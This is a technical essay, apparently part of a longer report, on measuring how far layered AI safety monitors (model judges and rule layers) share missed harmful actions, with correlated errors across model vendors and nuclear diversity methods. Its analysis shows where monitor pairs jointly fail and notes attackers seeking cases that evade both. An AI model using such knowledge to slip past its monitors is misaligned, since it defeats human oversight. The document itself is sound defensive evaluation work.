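Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that this identity holds only if both monitors judge the same inputs. The identity is useful to an operator who has separate test reports but no joint count. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations in that situation. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases have a joint miss rate of 1% if φ is 0, about 3% if it is 0.25, 5.5% if it is 0.5 and nearly 8% if it is 0.75. If a joint miss rate of 5% would make the deployed system unsafe, the operator knows the joint test is worth running.

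Phi (φ) can understate how much two monitors' misses overlap when one monitor is much better than the other. By the lenient count, GPT-5.5 missed only eight harmful actions, and Opus missed six of those eight. If their misses were independent, Opus would be expected to miss less than one of the eight. Despite this heavy overlap, φ is only 0.25.

The reason is that two monitors can't share more misses than the better one has. The joint miss rate is therefore at most the smaller of the two miss rates. If p₁ is the smaller, putting P = p₁ into the formula gives the highest φ that the pair can reach:

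φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

This ceiling is 1 only if the miss rates are equal. For GPT-5.5 and Opus, the ceiling is 0.35, so their φ of 0.25 is about 72% of it.

### The effective number of layers

Yang proposes measuring the protection a second monitor provides by the number of independent monitors that would let through the same share of harmful cases as the real ones do. Phi does not measure this protection directly.

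If n independent monitors each miss a share g of harmful cases, the share that gets past all of them is gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate P and taking logarithms gives

n = ln P / ln g.

The real monitors usually have different miss rates, so g is their geometric mean, or √(p₁p₂) for two monitors. If the two monitors miss independently, P = p₁p₂ = g², so the score is exactly 2.

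For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.1054 and P is 0.0518. Their logarithms are −2.25 and −2.96, and dividing the second by the first gives 1.32, so the two judges together give the operator about as much protection as one and a third independent judges. The rule layer and Opus score 2.06, which is above 2 because they shared slightly fewer misses than would be expected if their misses were independent.

A pair with the greatest possible overlap scores 1 only if both monitors have the same miss rate. Otherwise it scores more than 1, even if the weaker monitor catches nothing that the better one misses, because g is higher than the better monitor's miss rate. The pair always performs at least as well as the better monitor alone, so the lowest possible score, or floor, is the logarithm of the smaller miss rate divided by ln g. Suppose a judge misses 5% of harmful actions and a rule layer misses 53%,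 including every action that the judge misses. The rule layer is useless as a backup, but the formula gives the pair 1.65 layers.

Yang ran into this problem with a second rule layer, a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Its pairs with the judges had an effective number of layers between 1.91 and 1.97, close to what independent layers would score. With complete overlap, they would still have scored between 1.83 and 1.88 (their floors), so the effective number of layers means little unless the floor is reported with it.

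*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was worth about 2.18 independent votes, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄), where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average φ over all pairs. This figure measures how much information the panel's votes contain, in this case on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, whereas Yang's number measures how rarely a harmful case gets past every monitor. For Haiku and Opus, the voting formula would give 1.40 instead of 1.32, so the two kinds of figure should not be compared.

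### Judges overlap, rules and judges mostly don't

By the strict count, the two kinds of pair in Yang's test came out far apart.

| Pair | φ | Effective layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges (6 pairs) | 0.33 to 0.60 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rule layer and one judge (4 pairs) | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

All six pairs of judges shared significantly more misses than would be expected if their misses were independent, but none of the four pairs of a judge and the rule layer did. Adding judges helped only slowly. The three Claude models together were equivalent to 1.46 independent layers, and all four judges to 1.65. Of the 560 harmful actions, 19 got past all four judges, or about one in 29, compared with about one in 3,600 if their misses had been independent.

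Yang reports no advantage from using judges from different vendors. GPT-5.5 scored 1.34 to 1.44 with the Claude models, slightly higher than the 1.22 to 1.32 the Claude models scored with each other. However, GPT-5.5's answers came from an older collection with poor records of how it was run, so the difference may be unrelated to the vendor. The DeepSeek judge, which had full records, scored 1.26 to 1.34 with the other four judges.

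These differences between types of pair seem more stable than the miss rates of individual monitors. Opus missed 48 harmful actions in one collection and 72 in another under different conditions, although its recorded version was the same. In the later collection, pairs of judges still scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and pairs that included the rule layer scored between 1.88 and 2.18.

### A more accurate monitor can add less

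By the strict count, the three Claude judges together let 32 harmful actions through. Adding GPT-5.5 would have stopped 13 of them and adding the rule layer would have stopped 28, even though GPT-5.5 had the lower miss rate on its own (9.8% versus 13.9%).

Yang also tested an upgrade to the rule layer, a pack of extra patterns for cloud services. It cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the upgraded rule layer stopped no more of the actions that got past a group of three judges, whichever three of the four were used. Nearly all of the newly caught actions came from one part of the test set, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The crude blocklist missed 85.7% of harmful actions, but it stopped two or three of those that got past each group of three judges.

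This result comes from one rule pack and fewer than twenty newly caught actions, so it does not prove that extra rules are generally redundant. It does show that a monitor's accuracy is the wrong figure for choosing a backup. A buyer needs to know how many of the cases the existing monitors miss the new one would catch, and has to run it on those cases to find out.

### The same table for false alarms

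A second table, of harmless cases, shows whether two monitors raise the same false alarms. If either monitor can block a request on its own, overlap here is good, because two false alarms on the same request stop only one request. In the stool-test example of Fanshawe and colleagues, 81% of people without cancer would have been expected to get two negative results if the tests were independent. In fact 86% did, because the two tests tended to give false alarms for the same people.

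The two tables can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of monitors. The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge showed no detectable dependence in their misses. But each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, including six that both flagged. If their false alarms were independent, they would share about one. According to Yang, the six were harmless commands that looked like attempts to probe a system or smuggle data out. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

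### What happened on unfamiliar cases

The 560 harmful actions came from three sets, two of which favored the rule layer. Its developers had tuned the rules on the first set. They had also written the second set, and they added a rule whenever a case exposed a missing one. The rule layer missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of these two sets. The third set covered cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, which the standard rules did not target, and the rule layer missed 46 of its 87 harmful actions (52.9%).

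Even if two monitors miss cases independently, one that misses half of all harmful cases will also miss about half of those the other misses. Yang therefore warns against reading the results as proof that adding a rule layer is enough.

Combining the three sets also makes the rule layer look more independent than it may be. Its misses were concentrated in the third set, where the published figures imply that Opus missed just one of the 87 harmful actions, compared with 58 of the 473 in the other two. In the combined data, the two monitors' misses therefore seem to overlap less than they would by chance, partly because the monitors had trouble with different subjects. If their misses were independent, we would expect 7.9 joint misses in the combined data. Calculating the expected number separately for each set and adding up the results gives about four, so the actual seven is somewhat more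 than expected.

Yang's own analysis by set supports the same conclusion. It uses the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rule layer missed with the odds that it misses one the rule layer caught. A ratio of 1 means the misses are independent. After adjustment for the set, the four pairs with the rule layer had ratios between 1.7 and 4.0. All four were above 1, which suggests some shared misses, but none significantly so. The ratios for pairs of judges ranged from about 7 to 43, so even after the adjustment, misses were more strongly associated between two judges than between a judge and the rule layer. The claim that a rule layer and a judge are worth two full layers is less certain.

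Results on another team's data give more reason for caution. Yang ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on 558 risky commands from RedCode-Exec, a public test set, and every monitor missed most of them. The misses of two judges again overlapped more than those of a judge and the rule layer. But the overlap between a judge and the rule layer was about halfway between independence and the greatest possible overlap, whereas on the original data it had been close to independence.

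### Finding no dependence is not finding independence

A test based on few joint misses will often fail to detect real dependence, so a claim of independence requires evidence that any remaining dependence is small. Before running the equivalence test, Yang required the 90% confidence interval for the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs that included the rule layer met this standard. The rule layer and GPT-5.5 shared only two misses by the lenient count, and their interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. Data this sparse can't show whether the two monitors share fewer misses than independent monitors would or far more.

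All four pairs did meet a second, looser standard, which required φ to be below 0.30. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also met it, although their odds ratio was 8.5. GPT-5.5 had so few misses that φ for this pair could not have exceeded 0.27 even if Sonnet had missed all the same cases. Yang had planned to reject any standard that an obviously dependent pair could pass, and therefore rejected this one. The results show only that the test detected no dependence between the rule layer and the judges, not that there is none.

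The test also could not show why the judges miss the same actions. Some actions may be hard for every monitor, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or the judges may share a weakness. To separate these explanations, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many monitors outside the pair missed it, then checked how much of the excess overlap remained among equally difficult actions. By the strict count, difficulty explained 62% of the excess when it was scored using only the other two judges, and 48% when the rule layer was included as well. By the lenient count, the figures were 54% and 32%. These estimates vary so much with the monitors used to score difficulty that an operator with two overlapping judges can't tell from such data how much a judge with different weaknesses would help.

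### When "send it to a human" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. The other judges each returned it for 2 to 17, and the rule layer for 3. Five of Yang's conclusions depend on whether "review" counts as a catch or a miss.

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and each Claude judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
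| Effective layers, GPT-5.5 with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Harmful actions that GPT-5.5 stops after all three Claude judges miss them | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer and judge significantly beat two judges, on the second set | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Both columns score the same answers from GPT-5.5. It is easily the most accurate judge and overlaps least with the others under the lenient count, but its accuracy and overlap are ordinary under the strict count.

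The lenient count is right for a product in which a person reads every escalated action in time and reliably stops the harmful ones, while the strict count is right if nobody reads them and the actions go ahead. Most products with human reviewers probably fall somewhere between these cases, and Yang had no data on reviewers to determine where. A test report should therefore give both counts, especially if one of the monitors escalates often.

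### How many cases are enough?

Good pairs of monitors have few joint misses, so measuring their joint miss rate precisely takes a large test. Even with the 560 harmful actions in Yang's test, the estimate is imprecise. The rule layer and Opus jointly missed seven of them, or 1.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%.

Sometimes there are no joint misses at all. On the first of the three sets, which had 129 harmful actions, the rule layer and any one judge together caught everything. This does not mean that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

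(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. It works when there are more than about 30 cases. For the 129 harmful actions it gives an upper limit of 2.3%, so even a perfect result on that set can't confirm that the joint miss rate is as low as 1%.

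| Joint miss rate to be ruled out | Harmful cases needed, if none gets past both |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 |
| 0.01% or more | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million or more | 3,000,000 |

To confirm the one-in-a-million miss rate calculated earlier for six independent monitors, someone would have to collect and label three million harmful cases, and the monitors would have to let none through.

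The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. The rule layer's miss rate rose from 6% to 53% when the subject changed, even with no attacker involved. An attacker who looks for cases that get past both monitors could do even more damage.

Both monitors have to judge every case in the test, including those the first would have blocked. If the monitors work in sequence, the logs of a running product are not enough, because the second monitor receives only what the first lets through. An operator can use the logs to count the known harmful cases that got past both monitors, but not the harmful cases blocked by the first that the second would have missed. Without that second count, the operator cannot calculate φ or the effective number of layers. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that accuracy estimates from this kind of sequential testing are generally biased unless the analysis allows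 for it.

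## Do AI models from different makers make different mistakes?

Models from different makers do make different mistakes, but those mistakes overlap far more than they would if they were independent. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant runs on one company's language model, and the pharmacy buys another company's model to check its replies. The two companies employ different people and train their models separately, so the models might be expected to make different errors. Engineers expected the same of separately written programs until Knight and Leveson's experiment. Yang saw no benefit from mixing vendors among a handful of model judges, but much more evidence comes from tests in which models answered exam questions or wrote code.

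### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers that more than 350 models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

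Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, random choices would match 12.7% of the time, and the average pair matched 42% of the time. Helm's rate is higher partly because random matches are more likely there. On a scale from 0 (random matching) to 1 (perfect matching), Helm scores 0.40 and Hugging Face 0.34.

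Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some of the excess agreement comes from the questions. Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt people who half know the subject, and two models with nothing else in common could choose the same one.

Agreement varied a lot between pairs of models. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one was apparently built on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Both models were wrong on about 22% of all questions. A customer who bought one to check the other would have got almost exactly the same errors from both.

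### Better models are more alike

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how features of a pair of models affect matching. The last row of the table is the sum of their estimates for the two models' accuracies and for the combination of the two.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 40% match | 60% match |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
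| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared mistakes. But on Helm, this reduction is small compared with the increase from choosing two strong models instead of two average ones, and most operators want strong models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It counts how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and then allows for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

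CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

For example, suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 65% of questions. If they are instead both right on 72 questions and give the same wrong answer on eight, they agree on 80%. CAPA is then (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 means they always agree.

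The full measure also uses each model's probability for every option. If one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and the other gives the reverse, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost the same. Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the results, so near-ties like this count as partial agreement.

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

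Nobody has established why more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Question difficulty seems to explain only part of the trend. Strong models get only the hardest questions wrong, and those might mislead every model in the same way, but Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to avoid it. Kim and colleagues mention research suggesting that different models are coming to represent information in similar ways. They also acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others, so better models may choose them more often. Mistakes in the answer key could also make better models appear to share errors, as wrong labels can in a test of monitors. Both papers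 date from the first half of 2025, and today's models are much more accurate, so the trend may not have continued unchanged.

### When the judge shares the mistake

These shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers to exam questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because the similar models were often more accurate. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine.

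In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

A judge model can overrate another model simply because the two make the same mistakes. If the judge gets a question wrong, it will pass the same wrong answer from another model. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong.

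This is a reason for operators not to use a monitor from the primary system's own family, at least where monitoring requires knowledge of the subject. If the pharmacy's assistant wrongly classifies two medicines as safe together, a judge from the same family may well make the same mistake. The risk is smaller for the check described earlier, which only has to detect a dose for an infant. Goel and colleagues did not test tasks where checking is easier than answering, and say only that similarity may still matter there.

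*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure the problem, based on Eckhardt and Lee's model. The measure is the share of the primary system's own errors that the monitor misses, divided by the share it misses among errors from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Suppose the pharmacy's judge misses 10% of the faulty replies that staff wrote to test it, but 25% of the assistant's own faulty replies. The ratio is then 2.5, and 2.5 times as many errors will reach customers as the test suggested.

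Ghanem also lists what two models can share, including training data, a common ancestor, training methods, and the tools and documents they work with. Switching vendors mainly changes the training methods. Models from different companies have usually learned from much of the same public text, and a customer may give both the same instructions and reference material. Ghanem argues from likely causes of shared mistakes and does not measure how much each one contributes.

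### Coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

Two groups repeated or adapted Knight and Leveson's experiment in 2026. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile-interceptor specification to five coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write, run and correct code. Using 23 models and three programming languages gave them 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test like the one used in 1986 and were then tested on a million random inputs.

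Most of these programs were excellent, and 27 never failed. But the failures of the other 21 overlapped heavily. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected if failures were independent.

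Using a different agent made surprisingly little difference. Four of the five agents ran only models from their own company, so two programs from different agents usually came from different makers. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, both failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%).

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will enclose them. Models from several makers made this mistake, in all three languages.

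Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The improvement is less general than these averages suggest, because the one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, the same number on which programs in each language had failed together, which suggests that voting removed the unusual errors and left the shared one.

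Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, without a coding agent's tools. They then calculated how much voting by three programs would improve results if the programs failed independently. Groups of programs from different models achieved 44% of that improvement, and groups from a single model achieved 27%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the wording of the request hardly helped.

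Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of relying on the size of a grid instead of how its values were arranged. Two monitors that share a basic flaw could likewise seem different on a small test and then fail together on other cases.

Their results contradict the 2025 papers on one important point, because the stronger models in this experiment had more distinctive failures. Weaker models shared crude errors that the strongest models avoided, such as writing programs that were too slow for large inputs. The measures also differ, because a programming contest doesn't provide a list of tempting wrong options as a multiple-choice exam does. The claim that better models are more alike has good support on multiple-choice exams, but it may not be true of other work.

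### Three models, one wrong diagnosis

In medicine, shared errors can be both common and dangerous. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three models on 200 written radiology questions. On average across four groups, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. The average was 6.5% when the models could also read passages retrieved from a radiology reference site.

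One group combined large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Without the passages, the models' majority vote was wrong on 29 questions, and all three gave the same wrong answer on 14 of them. With the passages, the vote's errors fell to 26, but unanimous errors rose to 18. If a hospital sent every disagreement to a doctor and accepted every unanimous answer, the doctor would see at most eight of those 26 errors.

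All three models had read the same passages, so a misleading or incomplete one could have pushed them towards the same answer, but an increase of four questions is too small to establish this. Giving models the same text can also help. When Wind and colleagues supplied notes written by clinicians, the group made only four unanimous errors, even though the notes included a distracting sentence. However, the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the notes, and hospitals could not arrange this for real patients.

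### Can writing style predict shared failure?

Pairs of models differ so much in how often they fail together that it would be useful to predict this before running a full test. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do so from the way models write. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 replies to each prompt from each model. Separately, they ran the same models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and recorded their wrong answers.

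The obvious approach is to compare what the replies mean. Tieman and Markou did this, but they also compared the replies with a file-compression program. Such programs shorten a text by exploiting patterns that recur in it. If two replies share many patterns, they take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The distance between them is

(size together − smaller size) / larger size,

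where all sizes are after compression. Suppose two replies shrink to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes on their own. If they take 2,200 bytes together, compressing them together has saved nothing and the distance is 1. If they take 1,600, the distance is 0.5.

This distance also picks up trivial differences, such as how often each model uses emojis. To remove them, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every reply, which keeps the mix of characters but destroys their order, and measured the distances again. They then subtracted the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled text. What remains reflects differences in how the models arrange text. The correction was essential, because without it models with more distant replies were slightly *more* likely to fail together.

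The study counted a shared failure when two models gave the same wrong answer, and adjusted for how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to that question matched. The adjustment accounts for tempting wrong options, which complicate the 60% figure from Helm.

Pairs of models that arranged text more differently shared fewer failures. The partial rank correlation between this difference and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking of the pairs was the exact reverse of the other, and 0 would mean no relationship. Differences in meaning had a correlation with shared failure of −0.019 after adjusting for accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero.

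A correlation of −0.216 is weak, and the compression measure accounts for less than 5% of the remaining variation in the rankings (0.216² ≈ 0.047). The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but on six of them the interval included zero. The average score for shared failure fell by about half between the closest and most distant groups of pairs, from 0.167 to 0.086, so even the most distant pairs failed together more often than chance. The main analysis also did not adjust for the maker, and models from one company may both write and fail in similar ways. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing distant models would make a combined system more reliable. At best, an operator could use the measure to draw up a shortlist.

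### From exam questions to blocking decisions

Almost none of this evidence comes from monitors deciding whether to block something, and some of the figures don't apply to such monitors at all. The clearest example is the 60% agreement on Helm, which measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For two monitors that can only allow or block, that figure is always 100%, because there is only one wrong option. The operator needs to know how often both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues deliberately left out of their main measure.

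CAPA transfers better because it counts every answer. It equals φ on a set of harmful cases if two monitors have equal miss rates and can only allow or block. For example, CAPA and φ are both 0.43 for Claude Haiku and Claude Opus in Yang's test. The score used by Tieman and Markou depends on both how often two models are wrong on the same question and how often they then choose the same wrong answer. They acknowledge that they have not separated these two effects. Writing style won't help anyone select a monitor if it mainly predicts which tempting option a model will choose.

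In the task closest to monitoring, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They calculated each model's error by subtracting a human's rating from the model's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because any mistake in the human's rating affects every model's calculated error and makes the errors look more alike.

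In a simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even when 20 employers used 20 different models, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the result shows how similar the yes-or-no decisions of 20 different models can be.

Voting results also need careful interpretation. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination of models that beat the best single model, and the groups in the radiology test did slightly worse on average than their best members. This can happen because two weak models can outvote a strong one, which isn't a risk for a backup monitor that can block on its own.

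The finding most likely to generalize is that having different makers is poor evidence that two models make different errors. This holds for exam questions, code and radiology, although the amount of overlap varies with the task. A joint test like Yang's would have revealed the shared errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, which nobody could have predicted from knowing who made them.

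## Which differences in design reduce shared failures?

The most promising differences are in the inputs two systems use and how they reach a decision. A different maker or team probably helps less. This is because two systems fail together only when both contain the same fault and one situation triggers it in both at once, according to *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A design difference can keep the fault out of one system or stop a single situation from triggering it in both.

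The pharmacy's assistant and its monitor could share anything from the written policy to the server room. Each shared item needs a different remedy, and some remedies cost much more than others.

### The same policy and the same examples

Suppose the pharmacy's policy covers medicine doses for small children but accidentally omits vitamin drops, which can also harm a baby in large amounts. If the assistant recommends ten times the right amount of the drops, any monitor that follows the same policy will let the reply through. A monitor from another company wouldn't help, because the pharmacy would give it the same policy.

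One remedy is to write the monitor's rules separately, starting from the harms to prevent rather than from the assistant's instructions. The National Academies suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, because good agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid. But two sets of rules will sometimes conflict, and each conflict either blocks a reply that the assistant's policy allows or takes up a pharmacist's time. Somebody also has to keep both sets up to date.

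Training examples can cause the same problem. The National Academies point out that a learned component's examples are its specification and never cover every situation. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are therefore much like two programmers working from the same requirements document. In one case the National Academies describe, a program for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A second program trained on the same photographs could easily learn the same shortcut, even if a different team built it. Wrong labels spread in the same way. If the pharmacy's staff labelled replies containing "half a teaspoon" as harmless, both classifiers would learn to allow them.

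Training two classifiers on separate examples, labelled by different people, removes shared training data as a cause of shared failures. But harmful examples are scarce and labelling is expensive, and dividing one collection between the classifiers gives each less to learn from. Dividing it can still reduce the number of harmful replies that get past both. Suppose two classifiers trained on the whole collection each miss 10% of harmful replies, and the second misses 40% of those the first missed, so 4% get past both. With half the collection each, they might both miss 14%. But if the second now missed only 20% of the replies that the first missed, just 2.8% would get past both, so the pair would do better even though each classifier would do worse when tested alone.

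### The same base model

Developers often make a safety classifier by giving an existing language model some extra training. If the primary system comes from the same base model, the two start with the same gaps.

The National Academies explain how such gaps arise in novelty detectors, which should raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. A neural network learns to represent only the features that its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other way, the network represents it as something familiar, and the detector misses it. A monitor that reuses the primary system's internal representations takes little compute, but it can't detect a difference that those representations leave out.

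Using a different base model for the monitor requires a second contract and more testing whenever either model changes. The monitor may also be less accurate if the operator already uses the best available model as the primary system. The benefit is uncertain because models from different companies share many errors.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which a panel of models votes on an AI agent's proposed changes to a company's cloud servers. When the models come from one family, the system cautiously treats their failures as highly correlated, up to complete dependence, unless there is better evidence about their joint errors.

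### The same evidence

He and Yu give an example of how a monitor can inherit a mistake from the system it checks. A database agent that needs to free disk space finds a folder of backups named "active". The agent takes the name to mean that the backups are still being compiled, and decides to delete them. They are actually the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

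A monitor that reads only the agent's explanation might well accept the same misreading, while one that looks up how the company uses the folder is much more likely to catch it. He and Yu give each model on the panel its own read-only access to selected logs and settings. But all the models also receive the same record of the agent's observations and reasoning, and stale information in that record could mislead the whole panel.

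Nuclear engineers use different measurements for the same reason. A safety system can shut down a reactor based on either its pressure or its neutron flux (a measure of the nuclear reaction), so a mistake in one measurement doesn't disable both triggers. The pharmacy could similarly use one monitor that reads the whole conversation and another that reads only the final reply. The first could work out the dose in "half of what you gave her brother", while nothing earlier in the conversation could mislead the second.

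Gathering more information takes time, and a monitor may need access to private records. Sometimes there is no second source to consult. According to the NRC study, the measurements available in a plant limit how far engineers can take this approach.

### The same method

A monitor that uses a different method may fail on different cases, as the rule layer and the model judges mostly did in Yang's test. But the different method is often weaker. Yang's rule layer did badly on subjects that its standard rules did not target, and rules need regular updates.

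He and Yu tested a panel that combined several differences. It used models from different families, gave them roles such as security auditor or database administrator, and let some roles veto a change. On 500 invented scenarios, a single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the mixed panel approved 0.3%. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk of the change.

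This is a large improvement, but diversity may explain only part of it. The panel also had more models, and vetoes reduce approvals whatever the panel's composition. He and Yu report that it did better than panels of similar models too, which is a fairer comparison. However, they tested their own system on their own scenarios and left the ambiguous ones out of the safety results, although monitors may be most likely to fail together on ambiguous cases.

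### The same maker, servers and release date

A company that sells both the assistant and the monitor has a commercial reason to make both lenient, because customers complain mainly about blocked replies. Buying the monitor from another company may not solve this, because that company faces the same complaints. The pharmacy could instead let its chief pharmacist set the monitor's threshold, and judge her on both the complaints and the harm that gets through. The pharmacy would then have to accept more blocked replies.

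Shared servers are easier to deal with. The operator can run the monitor in another data centre or with another cloud provider, which adds cost and some delay. But the monitor and the AI system may still depend on the same login service or the same program for preparing text. If an update to that program cuts off the end of long messages, neither will see the missing text.

A simple precaution is to update the two systems on different days, so that one still runs the old version if the update is faulty. The NRC study similarly recommends restarting long-running computers at different times, which makes them less likely to all reach the same bad internal state together. However, staggering updates means that an urgent fix reaches one system late.

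### How nuclear engineers score diversity

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes diversity as protection against uncertainty. Engineers use more diversity when they know less or when failure would do more harm. Nuclear regulators had to decide how much to require when power plants began replacing analogue safety equipment with computers. Every copy of a program has the same faults, so the change could undermine earlier assumptions about which components fail independently. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (National Research Council, 1997) says that a plant has to redo its safety evaluation if this happens.

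The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a nuclear plant to have a different means of protection if a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, and to document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it too. This backup must be of sufficient quality but need not meet the full standard for safety equipment.

To find where a plant needs such an alternative, engineers use a procedure from Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994). They divide the control system into blocks, such as computers and networks, and treat two blocks as identical unless they are acceptably unlikely to fail together. They then assume that all the identical blocks fail at once and calculate whether the plant would stay within its safety limits. They do not multiply the blocks' failure probabilities, because that would assume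 the blocks fail independently.

An AI operator could use the same procedure without knowing any failure rates. The pharmacy would assume first that its policy is wrong, then that the base model misunderstands a certain kind of message, then that the cloud provider is down. Each time, it would ask what would still stop a dangerous reply from reaching a parent.

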